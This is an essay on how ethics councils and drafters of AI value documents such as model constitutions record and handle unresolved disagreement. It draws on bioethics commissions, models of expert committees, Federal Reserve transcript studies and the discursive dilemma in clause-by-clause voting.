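# How Expert Bodies That Set AI Values Should Record and Act on Unresolved Disagreement

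## Ethics councils, AI value documents and kinds of disagreement

An ethics council is a standing or temporary body of experts that advises on moral questions in policy. Usually a government appoints it, though hospitals, professional associations and drug companies have formed councils of their own. Most of the experience comes from bioethics, the branch of ethics concerned with medicine and the life sciences. The United States alone had nine federal bioethics bodies between 1974 and 2017, according to Brian and Cook-Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*

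Councils advise a president, minister or legislature on pending decisions. They also educate professionals and the public by laying out the arguments about a new technology. Some draft rules as well. The American commission of 1974, for example, wrote reports on research with human subjects that regulators turned into federal regulations. Brian and Cook-Deegan list both crystallising consensus and identifying points of disagreement among the uses of councils, so a council that publishes its members' disagreements may be serving one of its purposes.

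*The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) gives two reasons to expect disagreement on ethics committees. Institutions turn to a committee when they need a single position and their own members give conflicting answers, so the committee seldom gets easy questions. Its members also tend to differ in outlook and expertise, which gives more weight to whatever they eventually agree on but makes it unlikely that they agree at the start.

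People who write down values for artificial intelligence face similar questions. AI principles are a published list of values or requirements for AI systems in general, such as the 2019 guidelines from a European Union expert group. A model constitution states the intended values and behaviour of a particular AI model and guides its training or evaluation. The company Anthropic has published one for its Claude models, and its competitor OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec.

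AI principles are written for people, who must work out what a word like "fairness" requires of a given product. Developers use a model constitution to build the product itself. Carlsmith (2026), who helped to write Claude's constitution, explains in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that developers can give such a document to the model as instructions, but that its more important use is in creating and grading training data. Carlsmith adds that it should ideally cover the full range of the model's behaviour and make its conduct fairly predictable. A vague principle therefore leaves the choice of meaning to whoever applies it later, whereas anyone grading a model's answers against a vague clause in a constitution has to pick a reading on the spot.

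### Recording a disagreement and acting while it lasts

A body that cannot agree has to decide what to record about who disagreed, over what, and on what grounds. It also has to decide, as a separate question, what to do while the dispute is open: recommend a rule anyway, set a provisional limit, postpone, or leave the choice to somebody else.

In 1992 the ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing, the body that manages the American transplant system, candidly recorded a disagreement without settling what to do about it. Benjamin, who sat on the committee, recounts that its drafting group could not agree whether abstinent alcoholics with end-stage liver disease should compete equally for scarce livers. A straw vote split three to two. In the final document, the committee said it had reached no single position and gave the arguments on each side. Surgeons still had to allocate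 livers, and the document gave them no rule on this point.

Conversely, a council can issue a firm recommendation with no record of the objections to it. *Moral Compromise* (2012) distinguishes moral compromise with public agreement from compromise with public disagreement. Council members can sign an identically worded policy in both cases, but in the first they keep their objections private and in the second they publish them.

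### What the members disagree about

Members of a council drafting guidance on unresponsive wakefulness, a condition in which patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, might disagree about when a hospital may stop feeding such a patient through a tube. Their disagreement could be any of four kinds, or several at once.

Members of an ethics council may disagree about facts, as when one thinks a patient has a fair chance of regaining consciousness and another thinks the chance negligible. They may disagree about values, as when two members accept the same prognosis, but one believes that life deserves protection whatever its condition and the other sees no benefit to the patient in prolonging it. They may disagree about words, as when one says that tube feeding is not "treatment", meaning that it cures nothing, and another says that it is, meaning that it requires medical skill.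 Or they may disagree about the council's task, as when one wants the guidance to deal with the cost of long-term care and another replies that the minister asked only about the patient's interests.

*Can digital brain twins dissolve the uncertainties surrounding unresponsive wakefulness?* applies a distinction between factual and moral uncertainty to families who must decide for patients in this state. Evidence affects the two differently. Suppose two relatives would each stop feeding the patient if the chance of recovery fell below some threshold. If both set the threshold at 5 per cent, but one estimates the chance at 10 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, they will recommend different things, and a good enough study of similar patients can bring them to agree. If they instead agree that the chance is 1 per cent, but one sets the threshold at 5 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent,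 they will again recommend different things, but no study of recovery rates can show which threshold is right.

Evidence can still help even then. If better tests put this patient's chance at 0.01 per cent, below both thresholds, the members would agree on what to do but still disagree on principle. A member who holds that feeding must continue whatever the odds has a threshold of zero, so no figure will change that member's mind. Factual disputes may also go unresolved in practice, because the study needed is impossible or comes too late.

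When a dispute is about words, the members can restate their claims without the disputed word and check whether they still disagree. Often they will. For example, if the law lets a family refuse "treatment" but not "basic care", an argument over which term applies is partly an argument over who may decide. If the members disagree about what their task is, whoever wrote the mandate should settle the question, or the council should rule on how to read the mandate.

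In *Between Integrity and Pragmatism*, Magni (2016) calls a moral disagreement apparent if factual, semantic or moral considerations can resolve it, and genuine if none of them can. Benjamin argues that genuine disagreements exist because people's moral positions usually rest on a whole world view, including their beliefs about God, human nature, the limits of knowledge and the standing of animals. General principles, such as the duty never to treat a person merely as a means, rule out some world views, so Benjamin does not think they all deserve respect. But several reasonable ones remain, and they sometimes lead to conflicting answers to the same question.

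A council can rarely tell in advance which sort of disagreement it has. As Magni observes, nobody knows their own values perfectly, so two people who think they disagree about fundamental values may still change their minds through discussion. A council therefore has reason to call a clause a "contested provision" only if good-faith disagreement about it persists after informed deliberation.

### Forms of agreement

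Consensus means that every member accepts the text as their own view. Benjamin calls consensus complete when members agree on the reasons as well as the conclusion. He expects complete consensus to be uncommon, and most likely on questions so new that no member started with a firm position.

More often, the members reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Benjamin calls this "overlapping consensus", a term the political philosopher John Rawls used for agreement on principles of justice among people with different religious and philosophical outlooks. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw something similar when he worked for the American commission of 1974. The commissioners agreed even on quite detailed recommendations, but the Catholic and humanist members each justified them with reasons from their own traditions.

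Rawls's overlapping consensus is closely related to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on an outcome but not on the reason for it. Rawls had in mind parties who each have a developed doctrine that supports the shared principles. Sunstein's parties may agree only on a particular ruling or policy, and they can leave their deeper reasons unstated.

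Such agreements are quick to reach, and they spare people a fight over first principles. Raus, Mortier and Eeckloo (2018), in *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks*, imagine two hospitals that disagree about euthanasia but agree to transfer patients who request it to the hospital that permits it. They warn that the objecting hospital may still feel complicit, that a convenient solution may not be just, and that a dominant partner may control which conflicts are discussed. They also describe the reverse failure, in which institutions agree on a phrase such as the "desire to serve the human person" but disagree about what it means in practice. They cite a comparison of more than 500 companies' ethics codes that found substantial overlap and some identical texts. Lists of AI principles may have the same problem, because it is easy to agree on general words before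 having to apply them to a case.

In a compromise, the members accept a settlement although each thinks another answer would be better. Benjamin's main example is the British committee that proposed allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. In *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, Kappel (2018) describes a simple case in which Adele's moral view leads her to policy X, Betty's leads her to policy Z, and they settle on Y, which lies between. They compromise on the policy without changing their moral views. Zanetti (2011) adds that a compromise is less stable than a consensus because each side's support for it depends on the other side continuing to hold out. If Betty changes her mind, Adele no longer has a reason to accept Y.

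Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have a principled reason to compromise. Simon May argues that the reasons are only ever pragmatic, such as keeping the peace or getting a law passed. In his view, if X is the best policy, all things considered, then Betty's disagreement alone cannot make Y better. Kappel replies that disagreement can change which policy is best, all things considered. Adele may think X would be the best policy if everybody accepted it, and still judge that imposing it on people who reject it would wrong them. Respect for Betty is then already one of the reasons for Y when Adele decides which policy is best, all things considered. Kappel's reply succeeds only if respect is sometimes a strong enough reason to make Y the better policy, and Adele and Betty may also disagree about how strong a reason it is.

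According to Benjamin, a majority decision counts as the decision of the whole group only if every member agreed beforehand to settle the matter by vote, because each preferred either outcome to deadlock. Without that consent, the decision belongs only to those who voted for it, and it would be inaccurate for a report to attribute it to "the committee".

Benjamin also treats compromise and agreed voting as forms of consensus. This wider usage doesn't distinguish a member who was persuaded from one who gave way. The two can be hard to tell apart, and *Deciding Together?*, which deals with decisions in paediatric intensive care, finds that people readily conflate them. It helps to ask whether the member would choose the same text if the decision were theirs alone.

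### When a compromise preserves integrity

A member who endorses a policy they think second best may seem to have betrayed their principles. Benjamin notes this difficulty in his 1995 chapter and cites his earlier work for the argument that compromise can preserve integrity. Raus and colleagues present the main steps of the argument, drawing on his 1990 book *Splitting the Difference*. Nobody has a complete and consistent set of values, so integrity cannot mean never adjusting them. Willingness to compromise can also be one of a person's principles. Finally, which rule is best overall is a different question from which rule is best for this community now, so a member can compromise on the second without changing their answer to the first.

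This does not excuse every concession. *Reasons to Redefine Moral Distress* quotes the legal scholar Richard Huxtable, who thinks circumstances are ripe for compromise when enough of these features are present: uncertainty about facts and values, scarce resources, a continuing relationship with one's opponents, and a decision that somebody has to make. Benjamin's chapter gives a test for the content of the compromise. People cannot reasonably reject a coherent policy, even one that departs from their own morality, if it acknowledges the disagreement, includes important elements of their position, and respects at least as many reasonable positions as any workable alternative would.

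Benjamin's model is again the transplant committee, which gave medical benefit and fairness equal status in allocating organs. The committee wrote that this might not agree with "the personal morality of many people" and called the result a fair and workable compromise. Members who accept a text as a compromise can keep arguing for their original view, as Benjamin expects some of them to do. If a council publishes the same text as a consensus, it attributes to them a belief they do not hold, and anyone who later reopens the question appears to be breaking an agreement.

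The argument is weakest for people who hold absolute prohibitions. Someone who regards every embryo as a person may find nothing of that view in a rule that permits research for two weeks, and applying Benjamin's test will not change their mind. Consent under pressure is a separate problem. Menkel-Meadow (2016), in *Ethics of Compromise*, notes that critics consider a compromise unethical when one side obtains it through force or unequal power, even if its terms are moderate.

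### Two senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy can mean either a body's right to have its decisions accepted (the normative sense) or people's belief that the body has that right (the sociological sense). The distinction matters for councils because most of them can only persuade.

To judge a body's normative legitimacy, an observer compares its composition and conduct with a standard, which itself needs defending. Benjamin proposes a standard under which the membership is broad, members give every reasonable position a fair hearing, nobody dominates, and the agreement is informed and uncoerced. In his view, a consensus that meets these conditions carries some moral weight, enough to put the burden of argument on those who reject it. An observer can check whether a council met these conditions from its membership lists, minutes, drafts and published dissents, but not from an opinion poll.

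Polls are the right way to measure sociological legitimacy. Researchers can ask people whether they think a council is entitled to decide, and can run experiments that compare the answers of people shown a unanimous report with those of people shown a divided one. Compliance is weaker evidence, because people also obey out of fear, habit or indifference. Whether a government adopts a council's recommendations is weaker evidence still, since they may simply suit its plans. Brian and Cook-Deegan point out that there are no agreed criteria for judging national bioethics bodies, and that effect on policy is only one of several measures.

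Arguments for unanimity often shift from one sense to the other. Morris Abram, who chaired a later American commission, and the lawyer Susan Wolf wrote in 1984 that such a body has "only the power of persuasion" and so needs near-unanimity to have any effect. That is a testable prediction about how audiences respond. Even if it is correct, it gives no reason to think a unanimous recommendation is better founded than a divided one, since members may have agreed because they deferred to a forceful chair or ran out of time.

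## How mandates, voting rules and publicity decide which disagreements appear

A council's report is poor evidence of how far its members agreed unless the reader also knows what the government asked them for, how they voted, and whether outsiders could follow the discussion. Each of these can hide a disagreement, and some can exaggerate one.

### What members gain under different mandates

In 2001 two governments set up national bioethics commissions with almost opposite instructions. Austria's government told its commission to seek the "broadest possible consensus". President George W. Bush told his to set out competing moral positions in full rather than be guided by "an overriding concern to find consensus". His order, published in the Federal Register as *Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics* (2001), also let members offer several views on an issue instead of a single position.

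Under the Austrian instruction, a chair succeeds by finding wording that every member will sign. Often the quickest way is to delete the sentence that drew an objection, and members who care about the rest of the report have a reason to accept the deletion. But "broadest possible" does not mean unanimous, so a commission that tried to agree and failed could report a split without breaching its mandate.

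Members of Bush's council had more to gain from stating their own views well and less reason to look for common ground, so their reports could preserve differences that another month of discussion might have removed. A report without dissent is therefore weak evidence of agreement if the members were told to agree, and dissent is weak evidence of a lasting disagreement if nobody asked them to try to resolve it.

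Bush also relieved his council of any duty to devise regulations or approve projects. A council can more easily leave a question open when no official is waiting for a rule. Dresser (2017), in *Inclusion, Access, and Civility in Public Bioethics*, concedes that consensus may suit policy work but thinks seeking it can produce a "bland and anemic version of bioethics". She sat on Bush's council, so she is defending an approach she helped carry out.

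The wording of a mandate does not by itself determine which disagreements appear. Both commissions later published divided votes, as did Germany's national council. A mandate to air competing views also cannot supply views that no member holds. According to *On Bioethics in Public* in The New Atlantis, critics were confident from the start that Bush had stacked his council with opponents of embryonic stem cell research.

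### How one objector can make a text vague

Suppose nine people are drafting guidance on tube feeding for unresponsive patients and can publish only what all nine accept. Eight want to say that a hospital may stop feeding a patient who has shown no sign of awareness for two years, if the family agrees. The ninth believes feeding must never stop.

Each member will sign any text that they prefer to publishing nothing. Eight of the nine members would rather publish something, but the ninth is content with no guidance, because hospitals will then keep feeding patients. The ninth can therefore reject every draft that contains a time limit, until somebody suggests that "decisions about feeding should respect the patient's dignity". All nine can sign that, because the eight think it permits withdrawing feeding and the ninth thinks it forbids it.

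None of the nine members wanted a vague sentence, but they ended up with one because more people can find their own view in it. The objector's power depends on what happens if the talks fail. If hospitals already stopped feeding after two years, having no guidance would suit the eight, and the ninth would be the one who needed a deal. The ninth member loses the veto if the eight may publish their text with a minority report, a signed statement of the ninth's objections. The ninth can still influence how readers receive the guidance, but cannot control what it says.

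There is still a case for demanding wide agreement. *Voting to Persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2022) models an advisory committee whose members each have some private information and vote on a change of policy before a decision-maker, who sees the votes, makes the choice. The more attached she is to the status quo, the more agreement it takes to persuade her to abandon it. This gives some theoretical support to Abram and Wolf's claim that a commission with no power except persuasion needs near-unanimity.

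But in this model, votes persuade because they convey what the members know. A statement about dignity does not help a minister decide whether hospitals may stop feeding a patient, even if nine members sign it.

### Why experts close ranks without being told to

Members may hide their disagreements even when no one has told them to agree. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, working paper 2005, revised and published 2007) attributes this to members' wish to look competent.

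The basic model has two members, who must either adopt a project or keep the status quo, which is worth zero. The project is worth *p* + *µ*, where *p* is a known negative number and *µ* is equally likely to be +*u* or −*u*. Without further information the members should reject the project, but it is worth adopting if *µ* is positive.

Each member privately receives a good or bad signal about *µ*. A competent member's signal is always right, and an incompetent member's is a coin toss. Nobody, including the members, knows who is competent, but everybody knows that each member is competent with probability *π*. Before they vote, the members can tell each other what signals they received, and the project goes ahead only if both vote for it. Outsiders see the decision but never learn whether it was right. Each member cares about the value of the project and, with weight *λ*, about the probability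 outsiders assign to that member being competent.

Two competent members always receive the same signal, so if two members' signals conflict, at least one of them is incompetent. If each member is competent with probability *π* = 1/2, the signals match with probability 5/8, and the probability that they match and a given member is competent is 3/8. An outsider would therefore raise the estimated probability that this member is competent from 50 to 60 per cent after learning that the signals matched, or lower it to 33 per cent after learning that they conflicted.

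After deciding, both members want to claim that their signals supported the decision. A member whose signal pointed the other way gains nothing by admitting it, because the admission would damage both members' reputations. Outsiders understand this incentive, so they ignore what the members say and judge them by the decision alone.

The same motive can change the decision itself. If the members vote for the project only when both signals are good, adoption reveals that they agreed. Rejection may mean two bad signals or a conflict. The members' reputations are then:

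- after adoption, *π*(1 + *π*)/(1 + *π*²), which is 60 per cent when *π* is one half;
- after rejection, *π*(3 − *π*)/(3 − *π*²), which is about 45 per cent.

When members' signals conflict, adopting the project has an average value of *p*, which is negative, but improves each member's reputation by about 0.145. Members who put a large enough weight on reputation (here, more than about 6.9 times the size of *p*) will sometimes adopt a project they expect to do more harm than good. They cannot do it every time, because adoption would then no longer be a sign of agreement.

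Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that members would speak with one voice even if the truth would eventually come out. After pooling their information in private, they can all see which view is most likely to prove correct, and each will claim to have held it.

In a laboratory experiment, people had an incentive to present a united front but followed it less strictly than the model predicts. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, had some participants form two-person committees and others rate their ability. As predicted, the raters thought better of committees that adopted the risky project. But when members' signals conflicted, committees whose pay depended on the ratings adopted it no more often than committees whose pay did not. When members could also state how confident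 they were in the decision, about half of those with a reputation at stake made statements that depended on the signals they had seen, whereas the model predicts that all of them would say the same thing whatever they saw.

### Does the argument apply to values?

Visser and Swank assume that the members want the same thing from the project and differ only in what they know about it. Under that assumption, a disagreement shows that somebody is incompetent. But if two council members disagree only about values, neither has necessarily made a mistake. Outsiders who understand this have no reason to think less of either member, so the argument for a united front no longer applies.

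Outsiders may not distinguish moral disagreements from factual ones. Some believe that moral questions have right answers which a good ethicist would find, so to them a split among ethicists looks much like a split among engineers. Others can't tell which kind of dispute it was, because a vote of five to four looks the same whether the members disagreed about recovery rates or about the value of life.

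Concern for reputation can also make people dissent more. Visser and Swank mention an academic adviser who wants to seem independent, and a representative who wants to show his group that he voted as it wished. Ethics councils often include both sorts of people. If a bishop and a patients' advocate sit on the same council, their communities may punish them for agreeing too readily, so their published disagreement may be wider than their private one.

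Members may also want to appear impartial. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) study a committee whose members have different policy preferences and want outsiders to think them both competent and unbiased. They find that members suppress their own leanings, which on balance improves their advice. Their committee sets interest rates, where a personal taste for high or low rates is a source of error. On an ethics council, a member's leaning may be the outlook the government appointed them to represent. If they suppress it to look impartial, the council misses part of what it was set up to consider.

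The case for unanimity also depends on whether members share values. In Visser and Swank's two-person model, requiring both votes protects the public when members cannot misrepresent their information, because the member who cares less about reputation then decides the outcome. They warn that this holds only if members agree beforehand on what the project is worth. Otherwise, the most conservative member would gain a great deal of power and the committee would probably deadlock. Roughly the same thing happened to the nine people drafting guidance on tube feeding.

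### What changed when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence on publicity comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. It has seven governors and the presidents of twelve regional banks. All join the discussion, but only twelve vote at each meeting. From the 1970s the staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later new ones too, with a five-year delay.

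Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking in private with what they said when they expected the public to read it. The transcripts also show more disagreement than the formal votes do. Meade (2005) coded the meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that voting members spoke against the proposed interest rate 11.8 per cent of the time, while 7.5 per cent of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote at that meeting spoke against the rate 19.3 per cent of the time. Iaryczower and colleagues put spoken disagreement with the final decision at 22 per cent and formal dissent at 7 per cent for 1970 to 2008.

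Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared the years before and after the change and concluded that publication had made members less willing to dissent. Swank and colleagues report counts from the same data, excluding 1993. Voting members voiced 48 dissents among 325 stated opinions in the 32 meetings before that year, and 27 among 320 in the 32 meetings after it. Formal dissents fell from 35 to 13.

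This kind of comparison can't rule out that the members had less to argue about after 1993. Swank and colleagues doubt that explanation because, by their measure, the committee faced eight unusual situations in the later period and five in the earlier one, but those numbers are small.

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) has a stronger design. It covers 1989 to 1997 and follows the 19 people who were members when the news broke, using software to count their contributions and sort the words into topics. It compares newcomers with veterans. Changes in the economy affect both groups, but publicity should affect newcomers more because they are still building their reputations.

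After the change, members spoke less often but at greater length in the part of the meeting where they debate what to do about interest rates. The average member made 15.7 per cent fewer statements and asked 29.4 per cent fewer questions, but spoke 29.9 per cent more words. Some of the fall in statements and questions may be due to the staff, who began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

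The comparison with veterans avoids that problem as long as the editors treated everyone alike. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, newcomers cut their statements by 34 per cent of the earlier average and their questions by 52 per cent. Their estimated probability of going along with Greenspan rose by 3.5 per cent. Hansen and colleagues inferred this small increase from the topics that members discussed. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct coding of dissent instead, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. The evidence that debate became stiffer is therefore stronger than the evidence that newcomers in particular stopped dissenting.

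Publicity also had benefits. Newcomers cited more numbers in the opening discussion of the economy and covered a wider range of topics. The topics they raised became better predictors of what Greenspan and the others discussed later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. Iaryczower and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different method. From 5,570 recommendations made in 347 meetings, they estimate that transparency made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, although it made them less accurate in booms.

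Some of the disagreement may have moved out of the meeting. Greenspan had warned Congress that members would settle matters one to one beforehand, and Swank and colleagues think they did. Spoken dissents by governors fell from 17 to 5, but those by regional presidents fell only from 31 to 22. The governors worked together in Washington, and one of them, Laurence Meyer, described a frank exchange at their own meeting the day before the full meeting. Meyer joined in 1996, so he could not say whether the practice was new. Private meetings among governors can't explain everything, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left the governors out.

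Iaryczower and colleagues also find that publicity reduced governors' disagreement more than presidents'. The presidents' recommendations began to follow unemployment in their own regions more closely. One explanation is that presidents now had a public record to show people at home, like Visser and Swank's representative who wants his group to know how he voted.

This evidence comes from a committee that argues mostly about facts. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), members who seem more tolerant of inflation often just have a different belief about how many jobs would be lost in bringing it down. The committee is therefore a fair test of the united-front model, but it is less certain that the results apply to ethics councils. Iaryczower and colleagues could calculate whether publicity made interest-rate decisions more accurate, but nobody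 can do the same for a council's moral recommendations.

The change in how members talk is more likely to carry over to an ethics council. According to Renes and Visser, Fehrler and Hughes found in a committee experiment, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, that transparency discouraged people from sharing information freely and from changing their minds. This would seriously harm an ethics council, whose members question one another to find out whether a moral disagreement is genuine or only apparent. It also makes it harder to check from the minutes that every position had a fair hearing, because members may respond to one another differently when they expect outsiders to read the minutes. A council can avoid part of the problem by publishing its members' final positions and reasons but not a transcript of their discussion.

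### Voting clause by clause

Even members who speak frankly and vote honestly can produce a text that misrepresents their views. Suppose three people drafting a model constitution vote separately on three statements: that mass political persuasion by AI is harmful, that the drawbacks of refusing to help with it are acceptable, and that the model should refuse. All three people agree that the model should refuse if and only if the first two statements are true.

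| | Persuasion is harmful | Refusing is an acceptable cost | The model should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Clara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three holds consistent views. Ben thinks refusing would deprive too many legitimate campaigners of help, and Clara thinks the persuasion does no harm. But a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the drafters include every statement that wins a majority, their document will give two reasons for refusing but no instruction to refuse.

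The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed a similar problem in courts with several judges. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, give all members equal weight, decide every statement by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments. A drafting body has to give up at least one of these.

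With premise-based voting, the members vote only on the two premises and accept whatever follows. Here both premises pass, so the model should refuse. The document then contains a rule and the reasons for it, which helps people apply the rule to cases the drafters did not foresee. But two of the three members think the rule is wrong.

The result also depends on how the question is divided. If the chair replaces the two premises with one, "persuasion is harmful enough to justify refusing despite the drawbacks", only Amina votes for it and the rule fails. Members also have a reason to misreport their views. Ben can block the rule by voting that persuasion is harmless even though he doesn't believe it, and the record will then misstate his view.

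With conclusion-based voting, the members vote only on whether the model should refuse, and a majority votes no. A member who cares only about the outcome cannot gain by voting dishonestly. But the drafters have no shared reason to print, because only Ben thinks the downsides of refusing are too great and only Clara thinks the persuasion is harmless.

If the premises have right answers, the two methods can be compared by how often they reach the correct conclusion. Suppose each member is right about each premise with probability 0.7, independently of the others. When both premises are true, premise-based voting correctly results in refusal 61 per cent of the time, and conclusion-based voting 49 per cent. When exactly one premise is false, conclusion-based voting reaches the correct conclusion more often, 89 per cent of the time against 83. So the choice depends partly on whether the drafters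 worry more about failing to refuse or about refusing without good reason. The calculation makes little sense for a premise that expresses a value, and whether a cost is "acceptable" is at least partly a value judgement.

Premise-based voting suits a document that has to include reasons, provided the members settle the list of premises before they know how the votes will turn out. Conclusion-based voting is safer where people will act on the rule and nobody needs a common justification. With either method, the drafters can keep all nine individual votes. A later reader could then see that convincing evidence of harm would change Clara's vote but not Ben's, and that Clara's change would produce a majority for refusing.

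## Consensus by choosing members or narrowing the question

A council can produce a unanimous text without changing anyone's mind. It can agree on cases and leave out the reasons, answer only the part of the question on which its members agree, or recruit people who already agree. The resulting agreement may be real, but it covers less than a reader is likely to assume.

### Agreeing on cases

Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest included lawyers and theologians. They had to say when researchers could experiment on fetuses, children, prisoners and other vulnerable groups. Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalls one observer's joke that the country would now see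 "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote".

The joke was reasonable because the chairman, Kenneth Ryan, was head of obstetrics at Harvard, and another member, David Louisell, was a law professor deeply opposed to abortion. Gray (1995), who served on the commission's staff, writes in *Bioethics Commissions* that the members had four months to report on fetal research.

In Toulmin's account, the members avoided deadlock by taking one difficult class of cases at a time and comparing it with easier ones. To decide whether researchers may draw blood from a healthy five-year-old, for example, they might compare the procedure with a blood test at a routine check-up, which almost everyone accepts, and with giving the child a risky drug purely for other people's benefit, which almost everyone rejects. They would ask which of the two the research blood draw resembles more, and whether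 a parent's permission or the child's own willingness changes the answer. A Catholic and a humanist can reason this way together without agreeing on why children deserve protection.

Members later justified their recommendations in different ways. Toulmin concluded from this that they were surer of their shared judgements about cases than of the principles they cited, so the principles could not have been the source of their confidence. He thought appealing to principles even did some harm, because it led outsiders to think the members disagreed more than they did.

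Toulmin was defending a general view of ethics in which rules play only a limited part, so he had a reason to tell the story this way. Gray's account partly supports him, saying that the commission was more interested in finding recommendations its members could accept than in setting out a rigorous argument for them. But Gray also describes a group that worked unusually well together. The members elected their own chairman, met for two days every month, had dinner together on the first evening and often went through staff drafts line by line. Their trust in one another may have contributed as much to their agreement as their method did.

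Former members and staff told Gray that the commission had been willing to publish dissents, for example in its reports on fetuses and children, rather than settle for a bland consensus. Toulmin adds that when members were not unanimous, they knew exactly what they disagreed about.

Many of the recommendations became federal regulations. The report on fetal research led to the end of a congressional ban. Other reports shaped the rules on research with children and on institutional review boards, the committees that approve studies before they begin. Regulators could use these reports because the commission specified what researchers could do and to whom, and a regulation does not need a single philosophical justification. The law also required the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare to answer the commission in writing and explain any refusal. Even so, the department never adopted the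 rules it proposed for research on people in mental institutions, which Gray blames on bureaucratic inertia and the lack of any outside group pressing for change.

Agreement on cases helps less with a case that nobody discussed. In Toulmin's own history of Roman law, priests called pontiffs settled marginal disputes in early Rome without giving reasons, and people accepted their rulings because the town was small and trusted them. As the city grew, it needed junior judges, whom people trusted less, and rules kept their decisions consistent. A review board facing an unfamiliar study is in much the same position as those judges.

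The commission gave such boards some guidance in the Belmont Report of 1978, which appeared after the reports on fetuses, prisoners and children. It names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It does not rank them, so members could endorse all three and still disagree about which should prevail in a hard case. Some of the people Gray surveyed were troubled that the principles had become a "mantra" that others used uncritically.

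### Answering part of the question

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal. President Bill Clinton asked his National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice. Its June report, *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), recommended that Congress prohibit anyone from trying to create a child by cloning. The ban would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

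The National Bioethics Advisory Commission based this recommendation largely on safety. In its summary, the commission called any attempt to clone a child a "premature experiment" that would expose the fetus and child to unacceptable risks. Members also considered possible psychological harm to cloned children and the effects on society's moral and religious values, but concluded that these concerns needed more discussion before anyone could say whether they justified a lasting ban.

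Safety was a good basis for agreement because people with opposite views of cloning could accept it. Suppose one member thinks cloning a child is always wrong, and another thinks it would be acceptable if it were as safe as in vitro fertilisation. In 1997 both would have voted for a ban. If cloning became that safe, the first would vote to keep the ban and the second to lift it. Their joint recommendation does not show this difference, and their agreement would last only while cloning remained dangerous.

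Basing its case on safety also limited what the commission could ban. An argument about risks to children gives no reason to forbid cloning embryos for research if nobody intends to implant them. Baptist Press, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the commission had aimed for "the common ground of safety concerns" and that private clinics would remain free to clone embryos.

ETC Group, a campaigning organisation then called RAFI, criticised both limits. It objected that the proposal did not restrict embryo research. Its research director, Hope Shand, said that "a five year ban is no ban at all", because she expected that nobody would dare to try to produce a cloned baby for at least five years.

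The part of the question that the commission had left open soon came up again. In November 2001 the company Advanced Cell Technology announced that it had cloned human embryos. By April 2002 the Senate was evenly split on a comprehensive ban, according to a headline listed in Christianity Today's *Cloning*, and a few months later President Bush's council divided over cloning for research. In 2015, 18 years after the commission's report, The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* still called for a definitive prohibition in the United States.

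The commission does not deserve blame for this stalemate, because a different report in 1997 would probably not have changed senators' views on embryos. It was also open about postponing the deeper questions, and it proposed a date for returning to them. But its unanimous vote for a temporary ban gave Congress little idea of how the members would divide once safety was no longer the issue. The members could have recorded this by each stating whether they would still support the ban if cloning were safe.

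### Choosing the members

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which a British charitable foundation set up in 1991, usually publishes consensus reports. It recruits a separate working party for each major subject, so it has a good deal of control over who must agree. Critics have objected that its recruitment leaves dissenting views underrepresented. If they are right, some of the agreement in its reports results from the choice of members rather than from their discussion.

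A long run of unanimous reports on divisive subjects needs an explanation. Suppose one in five of the people qualified to serve on a council would reject a report's main conclusion and could not be persuaded to accept it. If the council chose twelve qualified people at random, the chance of getting no such objector would be 0.8^12, or about 7 per cent. The chance of this happening in three separate random selections would be about 0.03 per cent. A council with a long unanimous record may have avoided objectors, but its members may also have been easier to persuade than this rough calculation assumes, or they may have left the divisive point out of their reports.

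Selection can have this effect even when everyone acts in good faith. The Institute of Medicine's *Criteria for Success* (1995), a review of American public ethics bodies, advises against seating people who intend to champion a position, so that members are willing to deliberate. It recommends that the body hear from these people and include members who understand their views. However, whoever chooses the members may find it hard to tell a person who will not listen from one who has listened and still disagrees. Someone with equally firm but conventional opinions is less likely to look like an advocate, so the rule may exclude more people from one side than from the other.

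The Nuffield Council has sometimes recruited people who disagreed sharply. Its working party on animal research, which reported in 2005, included scientists and members of animal protection groups. They signed a joint statement but also described four different moral positions on animal experiments, including the view that all such research should end. Their joint statement is better evidence of agreement than one from like-minded members would be, though it could cover only what all of them accepted.

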